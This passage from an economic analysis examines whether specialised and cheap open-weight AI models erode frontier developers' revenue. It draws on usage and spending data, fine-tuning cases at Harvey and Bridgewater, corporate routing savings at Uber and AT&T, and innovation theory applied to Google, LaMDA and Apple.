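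Size is a slightly better guide, because small models are the natural choice for cheap, task-specific work. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lost share to larger ones. Low prices did not help the smallest models much. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 54 times as much per token as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro but had nearly 8,000 times the usage. Customers also tended to pay more than the median price per token for finance and health questions, where specialised models should have an advantage.

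Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. That market is large enough to support specialised models, and Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI built for programming, became the most used of the models that reason step by step before answering. But for most of the period, customers spent more than 60% of their programming money on Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models. This is probably the best evidence in the study that a specialised model does not automatically win a big market, even one with plenty of training data and fairly clear tests of success.

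Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see models that companies run on their own machines, and small models are the easiest to run that way. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, makes this objection at more length, arguing that small models are probably widely used for jobs such as translation on a phone or laptop. That seems right, but the post gives no count, and Mozilla.ai was promoting its own tool for tracking such use.

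OpenRouter's data leaves out models that people run themselves, but downloads give a partial view of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. The average downloaded model became 17 times larger over that period, so people who run their own models have not simply settled on small ones, although a large model can still have only one use.

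Open-weight models' share of usage has grown a lot since then. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by the research firm Sacra, estimates that Chinese open-weight developers alone accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's usage by June 2026. Open models' share of revenue is much smaller. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put them at roughly a third of AI usage but 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for the 4% but gives 20% for usage. Closed models earn about twelve times as much per token if Mozilla's usage figure is right, or six times if the 20% figure is. In a market like this, Gartner's threefold prediction could come true while general models kept most of the revenue.

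### Specialised models that fell behind

A company that buys a specialised model also runs the risk that general models will overtake it. The usual example is BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg built from scratch in 2023, using training text that was about half financial. It did better on financial tests than general models of similar size. Within months, researchers tried GPT-4 on several of the same public tests, and it beat BloombergGPT on most of them without special financial training.

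In *The Case for Specialized AI*, written for the venture investor Contrary, Chen and Burch (2026) are more optimistic about specialised models. They argue that general models are becoming interchangeable and that lasting value will come from specialised systems with private data. One of their examples is a case-law model that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built with OpenAI. Lawyers surveyed at major firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. But GPT-4 is now very old, and Harvey based its 2026 legal model on another developer's general model.

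That change of base is a reason not to rely too much on BloombergGPT as an example. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can switch to a better one when it comes out. It has to pay to repeat the fine-tuning, but it does not have to match a general developer's whole budget.

### A legal model at an eleventh of the cost

In July 2026, the law firm CMS discussed a Financial Times article about two specialised models that had done well against the best general ones. According to CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a legal version of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 matched a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) at an eleventh of the cost. CMS took this to mean the cost of training and remarked that an eleventh of a frontier training budget would still be a lot of money.

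The figure refers to the cost of running the models. Fireworks AI, which sells training and computing for open-weight models, did the work with Harvey and estimated that 100 legal tasks would cost $84 with the fine-tuned Kimi and $954 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither estimate includes the cost of training or preparing the training data.

Kimi cost only $75 before fine-tuning, so specialisation contributed nothing to the saving. A law firm could have saved even more by using the general-purpose Kimi without fine-tuning.

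The fine-tuning may have improved quality. The tasks came from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where a model receives a short instruction and a client's files and has to produce a finished document. It passes only if the document meets every item on a list written by experts. Fireworks ran Kimi on benchmark tasks, kept the work that met the criteria and trained the model on it. Kimi then passed 15 of 100 tasks, up from 11, while Opus passed 14. With so few tasks, a difference of four could easily be luck, and a difference of one means almost nothing. Opus met a larger average share of the criteria, 91.1% against 87.6%. "Matched" is a fair summary, but both models failed about 85% of the tasks, so a better system could still capture most of the value of doing this work reliably.

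Fireworks got its best result by combining two models. GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, did most of the work and could call Opus for guidance, which it did less than once per task on average. Together they passed 18 tasks for $368. A law firm that worked this way would spend less on the frontier model but would still want access to one.

### Harvey's second attempt

The Kimi example was soon out of date. According to Kimi's website, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the legal benchmark and found that the next version, Kimi K3, passed 26.7% of the tasks without legal fine-tuning, while K2.6 passed none. On 20 August, less than a month after CMS published its commentary, Harvey announced Tenet, a legal model it had built on K3.

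Fine-tuning helped again, and this time the gain was larger. In a later report on the project, Fireworks AI reported a pass rate of 19.7% for Tenet, compared with 10.8% for K3 without the extra training. (Pass rates from different testers are not comparable, because the testers use different graders and software.) So a specialised model's lead can disappear when a new general model arrives and then return after another round of training. However, Tenet came second on the main benchmark, behind a model that Harvey had not trained for the job.

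Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the computing cost about $1.1 million, not counting pay for the legal experts who helped create and check the training material. If a better base model makes Tenet obsolete after a year, Harvey has to earn back the whole cost in that year, so rapid progress in general models raises the yearly set-up cost of specialised ones.

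The running cost has also gone up. Tenet costs $5.92 a task, compared with 84 cents for the fine-tuned K2.6 and $9.54 for Opus 4.7 in the earlier test. The tests differed, so the comparison is loose, but a good legal fine-tune won't necessarily cost an eleventh as much as a frontier model.

Tenet is specialised in law, but it is also an agent. In training it worked through long assignments, sometimes taking more than a thousand turns to search files and write documents. Harvey has also trained separate models to review large sets of documents and search a law firm's past work, which its main model can call on. This arrangement looks a lot like Drexler's services, and it could reduce what a law firm would gain from an agent that also does accounting and marketing. But Harvey is selling a system that acts with little supervision, so the arrangement does not reduce the demand for such systems.

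Much of the specialisation is in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, rather than in the model itself. On a test of corporate legal work that Tenet had not seen in training, Tenet scored 74.0% and K3 scored 58.8%. But Harvey found that K3 reached 67.5% without Tenet's extra training when it ran in Harvey's own harness. More than half of the apparent gain could therefore have come from the harness. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project, tested a small open-weight model on the Legal Agent Benchmark and found that a specialised harness raised the share of criteria it met from 40% to 69% with no training. Most of the attempts to train that advantage into the model failed. Law firms that pay for a good harness around a general model are buying specialisation, but their spending on the model would still count as general.

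Low running costs also matter less than they might seem. *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review* describes a small fine-tuned model that checks legal bills for $0.50 per thousand, compared with $6.75 to $22.50 for the frontier models. It matched the correct decision 74.0% of the time, against 82.4% for GPT-5.5, the best general model. A company that checks a million bills a year would save between $6,250 and $22,000, which would barely pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time. For most companies, a specialised model of this kind has to be more accurate than a general one to be worth building.

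### A hedge fund's private judgement

The other case in the Financial Times article is more favourable to specialised models. The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted to automate the first sorting of the news, research and company documents that its analysts receive. Its paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, covers six such tasks. In one, a model has to recognise that a threat of new tariffs on China matters to US markets but that talk of taking over Greenland probably does not.

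Frontier models were right about half the time when Bridgewater just told them what to do. Its experts then wrote better instructions and reframed some of the questions, which raised the best model's accuracy to 78.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha identifies that model as GPT 5.5. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

Bridgewater trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on human-labelled documents. Labels from non-experts were unreliable, so the team trained a model on them and sent its own experts only the examples where the model disagreed with the label. After further training on the corrected labels, the final model was right 84.7% of the time. The error rate fell from 21.8% to 15.3%, the reduction of almost 30% cited in press reports. According to Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested*, Qwen had scored only 44.8%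 before the training, so specialisation accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The "fourteenth of the cost" again refers only to running the model, which Bridgewater said cost 13.8 times less per task. It excludes training and the experts' time. Bridgewater attributes the saving to the model's smaller size, so, as with Kimi, much of it came from the choice of base model.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the results come from an internal evaluation and that both companies have something to sell. Bridgewater's partner, Thinking Machines Lab, provides the service used to train the model. The evaluation also compared a model that had received extra training with frontier models that had received only good instructions. Bridgewater did not report how a frontier model would perform if its developer fine-tuned it on the same labels.

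Even so, this lead may last longer than BloombergGPT's. The correct answers depend on what Bridgewater's investors find interesting, which a developer of general models can't collect from the internet. Bridgewater also found that a newer general model, GPT 5.4, did only slightly better than GPT 5.2 and cost 43% more. A company whose experts have this kind of private judgement has a good reason to keep a specialised model if it uses the model often enough to justify the experts' time.

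Both 2026 cases start with a general-purpose model that someone else paid to develop. Kimi and Qwen can already read, write and follow instructions, and fine-tuning adds a fairly small amount to that. Customers may pay Fireworks or Thinking Machines Lab instead of OpenAI or Anthropic, which would then earn less. But the specialised models will keep up only if somebody keeps building better general models and lets others train them further.

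Bridgewater's success with a narrow model has not made it less interested in broader ones. It describes the document sorting as one of the simplest tasks its analysts do, and its stated goal is an "artificial investor" that can match or beat human experts across everything its investors do.

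## What cheaper models do to the earnings of general ones

A cheaper model can reduce a developer's earnings even if no customers leave. A law firm won't pay a dollar for a contract summary if it can get almost the same one elsewhere for a few cents, so the developer has to lower its price to keep the work. If this happens on enough tasks, the developer's next expensive model may not earn back what it cost to build.

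In 2026, several large companies described how much they had saved on AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut their prices. Prices are therefore under pressure, but it is much less clear that narrow models contributed much to that pressure or that it makes general agents less worth building.

### How a cheap model caps a frontier price

A customer who can choose between two models will pay extra for the better one only up to the value of the improvement:

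highest price for the frontier model = price of the cheap model + extra value of the frontier model's work

Suppose a frontier model's summary of an insurance claim is worth $1 to the insurer. A cheaper model's summary is slightly worse, so it is worth 95 cents, but it costs the insurer only 2 cents. The frontier developer can then charge at most 7 cents before the insurer is better off with the cheaper model. If each summary costs the developer 5 cents to produce, its maximum profit per summary falls from 95 cents to 2 cents. Over a billion summaries, that profit falls from $950 million to $20 million, which is too little to pay for a frontier model.

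Cheaper models limit what developers can charge for general ones much less on hard tasks. If a frontier model's analysis of a disputed claim is worth $500 to a customer and a cheap model's is worth $100, the frontier developer can still charge up to $400 more than the cheap model costs. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) rightly argues that Chinese models cap what anyone can charge for "merely competent output".

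List prices differ widely. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The cap also falls over time. *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*, a Czech newspaper column by Lazarevič, cites the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, work that sells for $1 today would sell for 53 cents in three months and 8 cents in a year, so a developer with a better model has to earn most of its return quickly.

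### How routing works

Few companies want to choose a model by hand for each request, so many now use routing software, which sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

The company first has to find out which models are good enough for which jobs. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) explains how Uber does this for software that reviews code. Uber's engineers collected real code changes with known bugs, then measured how many bugs each model found, how many false alarms it raised and what each review cost. They repeat such tests because the best choice changes every few weeks.

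When a request arrives, the router estimates the quality, speed and cost of each model's answer and picks a model. *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026) reports that AT&T's router makes this choice again at every turn of a conversation, so an employee's hard question might go to an expensive model and the simple follow-up to a cheap one.

Switching models in the middle of a long job can cost more than it saves. A model has to reread the whole conversation at each turn, but developers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. A new model has no cache of the conversation. In Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*, AT&T's Mark Austin said cached text costs a tenth as much, so the router accounts for the loss of the cache.

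An agent that has built up 200,000 tokens of history on Opus 5.5 can reread it for 4 cents, at the cached price of 20 cents per million tokens that Lazarevič gives. GPT-6.1 Sol's list price for new input is half that of Opus 5.5, but it would have to read the whole history as new input, which would cost 40 cents. Even DeepSeek would cost 3 cents, so switching to it would save very little on that turn. Routing therefore saves less on long agent sessions than the list prices suggest, unless the agent hands out small pieces of work that don't need the full history. Uber's agents work this way. The main model divides up the task and checks the results, while subagents running on a cheaper model carry out the well-defined parts.

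LiteLLM, the firm behind AT&T's routing software, compared routing with sending every prompt to Claude Opus 5. On 220 prompts from public tests, routing cost 40.4% less and kept 97.1% of the quality. On a much larger set of prompts, it cost 74.5% less but kept only 87.3% of the quality. LiteLLM has an obvious interest in good results. Its router chose between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, all general-purpose models from Anthropic, so a customer who routed this way would pay Anthropic less but still buy only from Anthropic.

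Routing makes it easier for customers to leave a developer altogether. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* argues that it turns models into commodities and could threaten frontier labs' margins. The payments company Stripe evidently expects routing to last, since it agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

### What four companies saved

Uber had a strong reason to economise because, according to its chief executive, it had used up its annual AI budget in about three months. From February to August 2026, the number of employees using its AI agents each week grew sevenfold and requests grew 9.4 times, but total spending has been roughly stable since April. Medisetty reports that the cost of a thousand requests fell almost 34% from its peak, and the cost of a session fell 52%.

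Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thought that open-weight models were probably Uber's biggest source of savings. The 34% and 52% figures exclude any savings from switching models, because Uber calculated them for a single model. Those reductions come from using the same model more carefully. For example, Uber's agents now run database queries through a short script instead of having the model read every intermediate response. This more than halves the tokens needed, even for a query that returns a single row.

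Uber also moved some work to cheaper models, and the possible savings on code review were large. According to Gergely's reading of Uber's tests, the most expensive open-weight model cost 30 cents a review, while frontier models cost from 50 cents to $2.50. But Uber hasn't published how much of its total saving came from switching models.

AT&T, which processes an average of 45 billion tokens a day, says its router has reduced AI costs by "as much as 90%". More usefully, Austin told The Information, in an interview Gergely quotes, that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56%, with a 2% fall in quality. In his heading, Gergely presents this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, which Austin did not claim. AT&T's developers still use frontier models for complex tasks such as writing code, and cheaper open-weight models for jobs such as summarising code they have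 already submitted.

AT&T aims to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. If it succeeds, the two developers will keep their current revenue from AT&T but lose the growth they might have expected from a company with 100,000 employees.

Pinterest reported the largest saving that came with a definite comparison. Its chief executive said on an earnings call (*Q2 2026 Transcript*, 2026) that each transaction on an open-weight model cost less than 8% of what a comparable closed model would cost. He also said the open models performed better, because Pinterest could train them further on its own data about what users search for and save. Pinterest did not say that it had previously paid the higher price, so the closed developers may have missed a potential sale without losing any existing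 revenue.

Anthropic lost revenue when Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which Lindy's founder said was ten times cheaper. He told NPR, in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, that Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, above the payroll for more than two dozen employees. The head of Comment.io, a start-up building a document editor for programmers and agents, told NPR he had stayed with the American models. He saw no point in saving a few dollars if his team then had to spend two or three more weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes.

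### Whether the developers' income fell

Individual companies have reasons to publicise their savings, so spending across many companies is a better guide. Ramp, a corporate card and spending software company, tracks what its American business customers pay for AI. It estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that those businesses' median monthly AI spending per employee fell from $7,976 to $7,205 in August 2026.

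The fall did not last:

| 2026 | Top 1%, monthly spending per employee, as first published | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| August | $7,205 | −9.7% |
| September | $9,568 | +11.7% |
| October | about $10,200 | +9% |

Ramp's dollar amounts for August and September are not comparable, because it added AI suppliers to its estimates in between and revised the earlier months upwards. On the revised figures in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the August fall works out at about 13%, and September spending was still 3.1% below July's. By October the group was spending more than the $9,873 that Ramp had given for July. The top 1% includes few companies, so some of the movement could be chance.

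Ramp at first thought summer holidays might explain part of the August fall. It later rejected this because companies were using more tokens while spending less. The average price had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September.

Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in October, while total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, companies used about 29% more tokens, which offset the lower price. Developers supplied much more work for almost the same money. This hurts their profits only if the cost of producing a token falls more slowly than its price. Ramp's data don't show whether it does, though Ramp attributes part of the price decline to more efficient models.

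Businesses' accounts to Ramp suggest that customers have the stronger position when negotiating long contracts with developers, and often get discounts. These contracts may therefore be adding to the price cuts rather than protecting the developers' income.

The most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of spending in Ramp's October data, up from 67.7%. Customers may be overpaying for some of that work, but they choose to pay even though cheaper models are easy to find. This evidence doesn't support the most pessimistic accounts, such as Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, which argues that almost nobody has any use for frontier models.

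### Cheap does not mean narrow

Nearly all the models that Uber, AT&T, Pinterest and Lindy moved work to, including DeepSeek-V4, are general-purpose. The companies' savings therefore give little support to the hope that specialised services would make general AI unprofitable. A company that replaces Opus with DeepSeek has found a cheaper supplier of general ability, and it may want that ability as much as before.

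Pinterest comes closest to a real case of narrow models, since it also runs compact models built for particular uses on its site. However, the 8% figure refers to the open-weight models, not these compact ones. AT&T has helped train a model for the telecommunications industry, but the 56% saving came from routing. It would be hard to tell from either company's figures how much narrow models contributed.

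In most companies, the cheaper model comes from the same developer as the more expensive one. Ramp found that the growth in use came from mid-priced models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms that offer open-weight models, and Ramp thinks the share using those models is lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones. On OpenRouter, Chinese models received about 48% of requests in one week of October, but OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models, so Ramp's figure probably better reflects what ordinary American companies use.

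Narrow models and cheap general models have opposite effects on agents. A narrow model that handles a task leaves less for an agent to do, while a cheap general model makes the agent cheaper to run.

Lindy sells AI assistants that manage people's email and calendars, so its customers are buying agents. Suppose a company like Lindy charges $50 a month for an assistant, pays $30 for the model and spends $10 on everything else, leaving $10 in profit per customer. If it switches to a new model that costs a tenth as much, its profit rises to $37. It could then lower its price to $30, still make $17, and attract customers who wouldn't pay $50. The developer of the expensive model loses $30 a month per customer, but the commercial pressure to build and sell agents increases.

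Buyers of agents make the same calculation. The Next Web reported that the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks thought token prices needed to fall by as much as 90% for adoption to scale. Uber has so far spent its savings on more agents, and it plans to add others. It wants a fleet of specialised agents, each with its own tests and a model chosen for it, because it finds them cheaper to run than thousands of engineers' individual sessions. These agents are fairly close to Drexler's services, although they run on general-purpose models.

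Some evidence suggests that cheaper tokens have not yet produced much autonomous work. Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian and Stevens (2026) reasoned in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that agents working around the clock would spread AI use more evenly over the week. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. They concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

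This is a useful check on claims about fully automated companies, but it would miss many agents. Uber's code-review agent starts when somebody submits code, which mostly happens on weekdays, so it may do the entire review by itself and still run little on weekends. Sunday's share would also fall if office workers' weekday use grew faster than the agents' use, even if the agents were doing far more than a year earlier.

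### When a squeeze encourages investment

Lower profits don't always make a company invest less. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by the economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, explains that a firm deciding whether to innovate compares what it would earn afterwards with what it earns now. Competition can reduce today's profit by more than it reduces the profit from being ahead, which makes innovation more attractive. The paper calls this the escape-competition effect.

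Suppose a developer earns $5 billion from its existing models and could earn $8 billion with a better one, a gain of $3 billion. Cheap rivals then push the earnings from its existing models down to $1 billion. If the rivals can't match the better model for a couple of years, the developer might still earn $6 billion with it, a gain of $5 billion. The developer is poorer than before whether or not it builds the better model, but it has more reason to build it. If the rivals catch up within months and the developer earns only $3 billion with the better model, the gain is $2 billion, and it has less reason to build than it did at the start.

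Aghion and his co-authors expected the escape effect to be strongest among firms at a similar technological level. For firms that are behind, competition can make catching up less rewarding. Combining the two effects, they predicted that innovation would first rise and then fall as competition increased, and they found this pattern in data on British firms and their patents. Under this theory, cheap models won't necessarily spur frontier developers to innovate more, because the effect depends mainly on how long a lead lasts.

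Anthropic's Fable 5 was an early test of whether customers would pay more for a better model. Ramp considered it the best on the market, and it cost roughly twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* took this as a sign that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for performance. One month is a short trial, especially for companies that need time to test a new model. But if the pattern holds for later models, developers will be less able to rely on better performance to escape competition from cheaper models.

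The lead was also short. Lazarevič reports that Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches the more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks and does a typical job for about 40% less than Opus 5. This cheaper model now limits what Anthropic can charge for its best one. OpenAI's flagship price also fell, from $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in June to $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol in October.

The developers are also still competing for easy tasks. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that, without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality and cost. By October, the Luna model sold alongside GPT-6.1 Sol cost a twentieth as much as Sol. OpenAI is defending the cheap end of the market while still building expensive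 models, which only partly fits the escape effect.

Customers still pay a premium for models that can handle complex work. AT&T keeps frontier models for difficult code, and Uber's cheaper subagents need a main model that can plan the work and judge the results. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, although their spending was below its summer high. Much of this work involves long sequences of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. A developer that wants to move beyond selling cheap summaries and chatbots therefore has good reason to improve its models at the things a general agent needs.

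Customer support could have the opposite effect. Its share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Ramp expects support teams to prefer fast, cheap models. If most future growth comes from work like this, a better frontier model will add less to a developer's income, even as companies use many more agents.

A squeeze could also reduce investment by making it harder to raise money. UA.News' *Витрати на ШІ-токени зросли лише на 1,5% у серпні-вересні*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by TechCrunch and Bloomberg, says that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round by about $10 billion and lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors may have had reasons other than token prices, and raising less money does not necessarily mean cutting research. Hao Yang, the head of AI at the software company Splunk, told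 Higgins in *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming* that spending on AI infrastructure across the industry was still "going up pretty rapidly" in November. Yang thought the industry was short of supply rather than demand. If he is right, lower prices will bring in customers the developers could not serve before, and the money for the next model will depend on how cheaply the developers can serve them.

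## What firms that already profit from narrow AI do

Falling token prices threaten Google and Meta less than OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Narrow models pick the ads, posts and videos that people see, and they made both companies rich well before chatbots had paying customers. A company may not want to launch a general agent if it would take customers from a profitable business, but that business also gives the company the money to build the agent.

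### When the new product replaces the old one

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an established monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because some of what the monopolist earns from the new product replaces what it was already earning from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a company earns $80 million from narrow AI and could build a general product for $40 million. Most of its customers would switch from the old product to the new one, so its earnings would rise only to $100 million. The company doesn't build the general product, because it would spend $40 million to gain $20 million. A newcomer would earn only $60 million from the same product, but it builds it because it has no existing earnings to lose and the full $60 million exceeds the $40 million cost.

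Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an established company also has to consider what happens if it waits. If the company would earn $100 million by building the product first but only $30 million once a newcomer built it, building first is worth $70 million, so the company pre-empts the newcomer. It would even outbid the newcomer for a patent on the product, because a single seller would earn $100 million, while the two competing would earn only $90 million combined.

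A company rarely knows whether a newcomer will appear. If *p* is the probability that someone else builds the product when the company doesn't, then, in millions of dollars:

gain from building = 100 − [80 × (1 − p) + 30 × p] = 20 + 50p

The gain exceeds the $40 million cost when *p* is above 40%. A company that thinks competition is unlikely will not build the product, but it will once a competitor looks likely, even if its narrow business hasn't changed.

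In the formula, the size of the narrow profits also matters less as competition becomes more likely. If the company earned $90 million from narrow AI instead of $80 million, it would gain $10 million less from building with no threat of competition, but only $1 million less with a 90% chance of it. If competition were certain, the extra narrow profit would not change the gain from building.

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever builds first can keep others out, as a patent holder might. In Kiedaisch's model, established firms have less to gain from innovating but move first, so they can discourage newcomers by spending more on research. That is much harder in AI, where newcomers have raised enormous sums from outside investors. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when the outcome of research is uncertain, pre-emption can succeed only if the new product isn't good enough to drive the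 old one off the market. A general agent that did everything narrow models do might be good enough to drive them off the market.

Even a company that fails to keep a newcomer out may build a general product in response, because of the escape-competition effect. If the product would bring its earnings back up from $30 million to $75 million, the company would spend $40 million to gain $45 million.

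### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google had developed a chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and discussed it at several developer conferences before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. But Google had not released LaMDA to the general public by then.

At a company-wide meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which relays a CNBC report of the meeting. Google was worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were seriously wrong. Dean added that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google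 Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

Google changed course within about three months. It demonstrated a chatbot called Bard in February 2023, and the demonstration went badly. Mollman (2023) reported in *Fortune* that employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead at another meeting in early March and were told that Bard was a companion, not search.

Chatbots had not become much more reliable in those three months, so worry about wrong answers can't fully explain both the delay and the reversal. The biggest change was the threat from a competitor, which is the change that matters in Gilbert and Newbery's argument. But the risk to Google's reputation had probably fallen too. Gizmodo (2022) contrasted Google with smaller start-ups that had little to lose from a chatbot's mistakes. Once millions of people had used ChatGPT and seen it get things wrong, the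 same mistakes from Google would have been less shocking.

Google's search profits also depend on its reputation. People use Google because they trust the results, and advertisers pay because people use it. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* describes search as central to everything Google does. A chatbot that confidently gave wrong answers under Google's name could therefore cost the company advertising revenue even if nobody used it instead of search. This is a commercial reason for caution, but it differs from Arrow's because the chatbot would damage search without replacing it.

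Pichai and Dean attributed the delay to fear of errors and reputational damage, so that explanation has the best direct support. A wish to protect search profits is a reasonable guess that fits the timing of the reversal, but neither executive gave it as a reason.

LaMDA is probably still the best example in support of the view that profits from narrow AI will hold back general AI. Google had an extremely profitable narrow business in search, and it chose not to sell the general product it had built. However, Google continued the research while it delayed the release, and the delay ended soon after OpenAI, which had no search business, released ChatGPT.

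### What AI Mode has cost Google

Google's later results suggest that a fear of losing search revenue would have been unjustified. Google now offers AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine. In October 2025 it told investors that its AI features were expanding search, not cannibalising it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Search revenue was growing quickly at the time, which supported the claim.

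Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first, even though the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that rapid growth in AI Mode queries had contributed to the slowdown because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode" (quoted in Search Engine Journal, *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, 2026).

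Schindler did not say how much revenue this had cost. According to Asianet Newsable's *Is Google Losing Search Momentum To AI?*, he called currency movements the largest cause of the slowdown. He also mentioned a change in EU import rules that affected some Asian advertisers, and the end of the advertising boost from the football World Cup.

His ranking does put a rough limit on AI Mode's effect. Growth slowed by about five percentage points between the two quarters. If currency caused more of the slowdown than AI Mode did, and nothing on his list pushed growth up, AI Mode caused less than half of it. That is under 2.5 points, or about $1.4 billion on the $56.6 billion that search brought in a year earlier. This estimate covers only the extra loss since the second quarter, so the total loss from AI Mode could be higher.

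The second Search Engine Journal article argues that AI Mode is the only lasting cause, because the effects of currency swings, a World Cup and a rule change all fade. Its author runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so he has an interest in the subject. Still, the argument seems right as long as Google earns less from an AI Mode query than from an ordinary search. That may change as Google introduces ads in AI Mode in ten more countries and adds them to follow-up questions in the United States (Search Engine Journal, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, 2026).

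Schindler also said that people would not otherwise have made most of their AI Mode queries. Those additional queries cannot reduce revenue, even if they earn little. So if AI Mode slowed the growth of search revenue, some of its other queries must have replaced ordinary searches that would have earned more. That would be an example of Arrow's replacement effect in search, which earns Google most of its money.

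Google expanded AI Mode even though it earns less from a search there than from an ordinary one. By July 2026 AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, and MarketBeat's *Alphabet Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that Google had combined it with the AI summaries at the top of its ordinary results. Pichai compared the change to the move to mobile phones, when Google also worked on the product first and the revenue afterwards. Competition gave Google more reason to accept the lower revenue, because it earns nothing from a question that someone puts to ChatGPT. Mint's *The AI paradox* (2026) notes that many people now go to ChatGPT or Claude for answers they used to get from search.

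### Apple buys a general model

Apple took longer than Google to offer a modern AI assistant. Its promised upgrade to the voice assistant Siri still had not arrived in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Apple gives up and lets Google take the AI wheel*.

On 12 January, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which Apple uses for its own AI features, would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new Apple models would help run a more personalised Siri, due that year. Apple had concluded that Google's technology provided "the most capable foundation" for its models.

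Neither company disclosed the price. TechBriefly (2026) cites earlier estimates of about $1 billion and a source who said the deal was not exclusive. It also reports that Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google.

Apple is a weak example of the replacement effect. It mainly sells devices, and a better Siri would make an iPhone more attractive without displacing anything Apple earns much from. Apple had also been developing its own models, so it did not stay out entirely. A simpler explanation is that buying was cheaper than catching up. If the $1 billion estimate is right, Apple will pay about 1% of what Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent in 2025 on servers, data centres and other long-lived assets.

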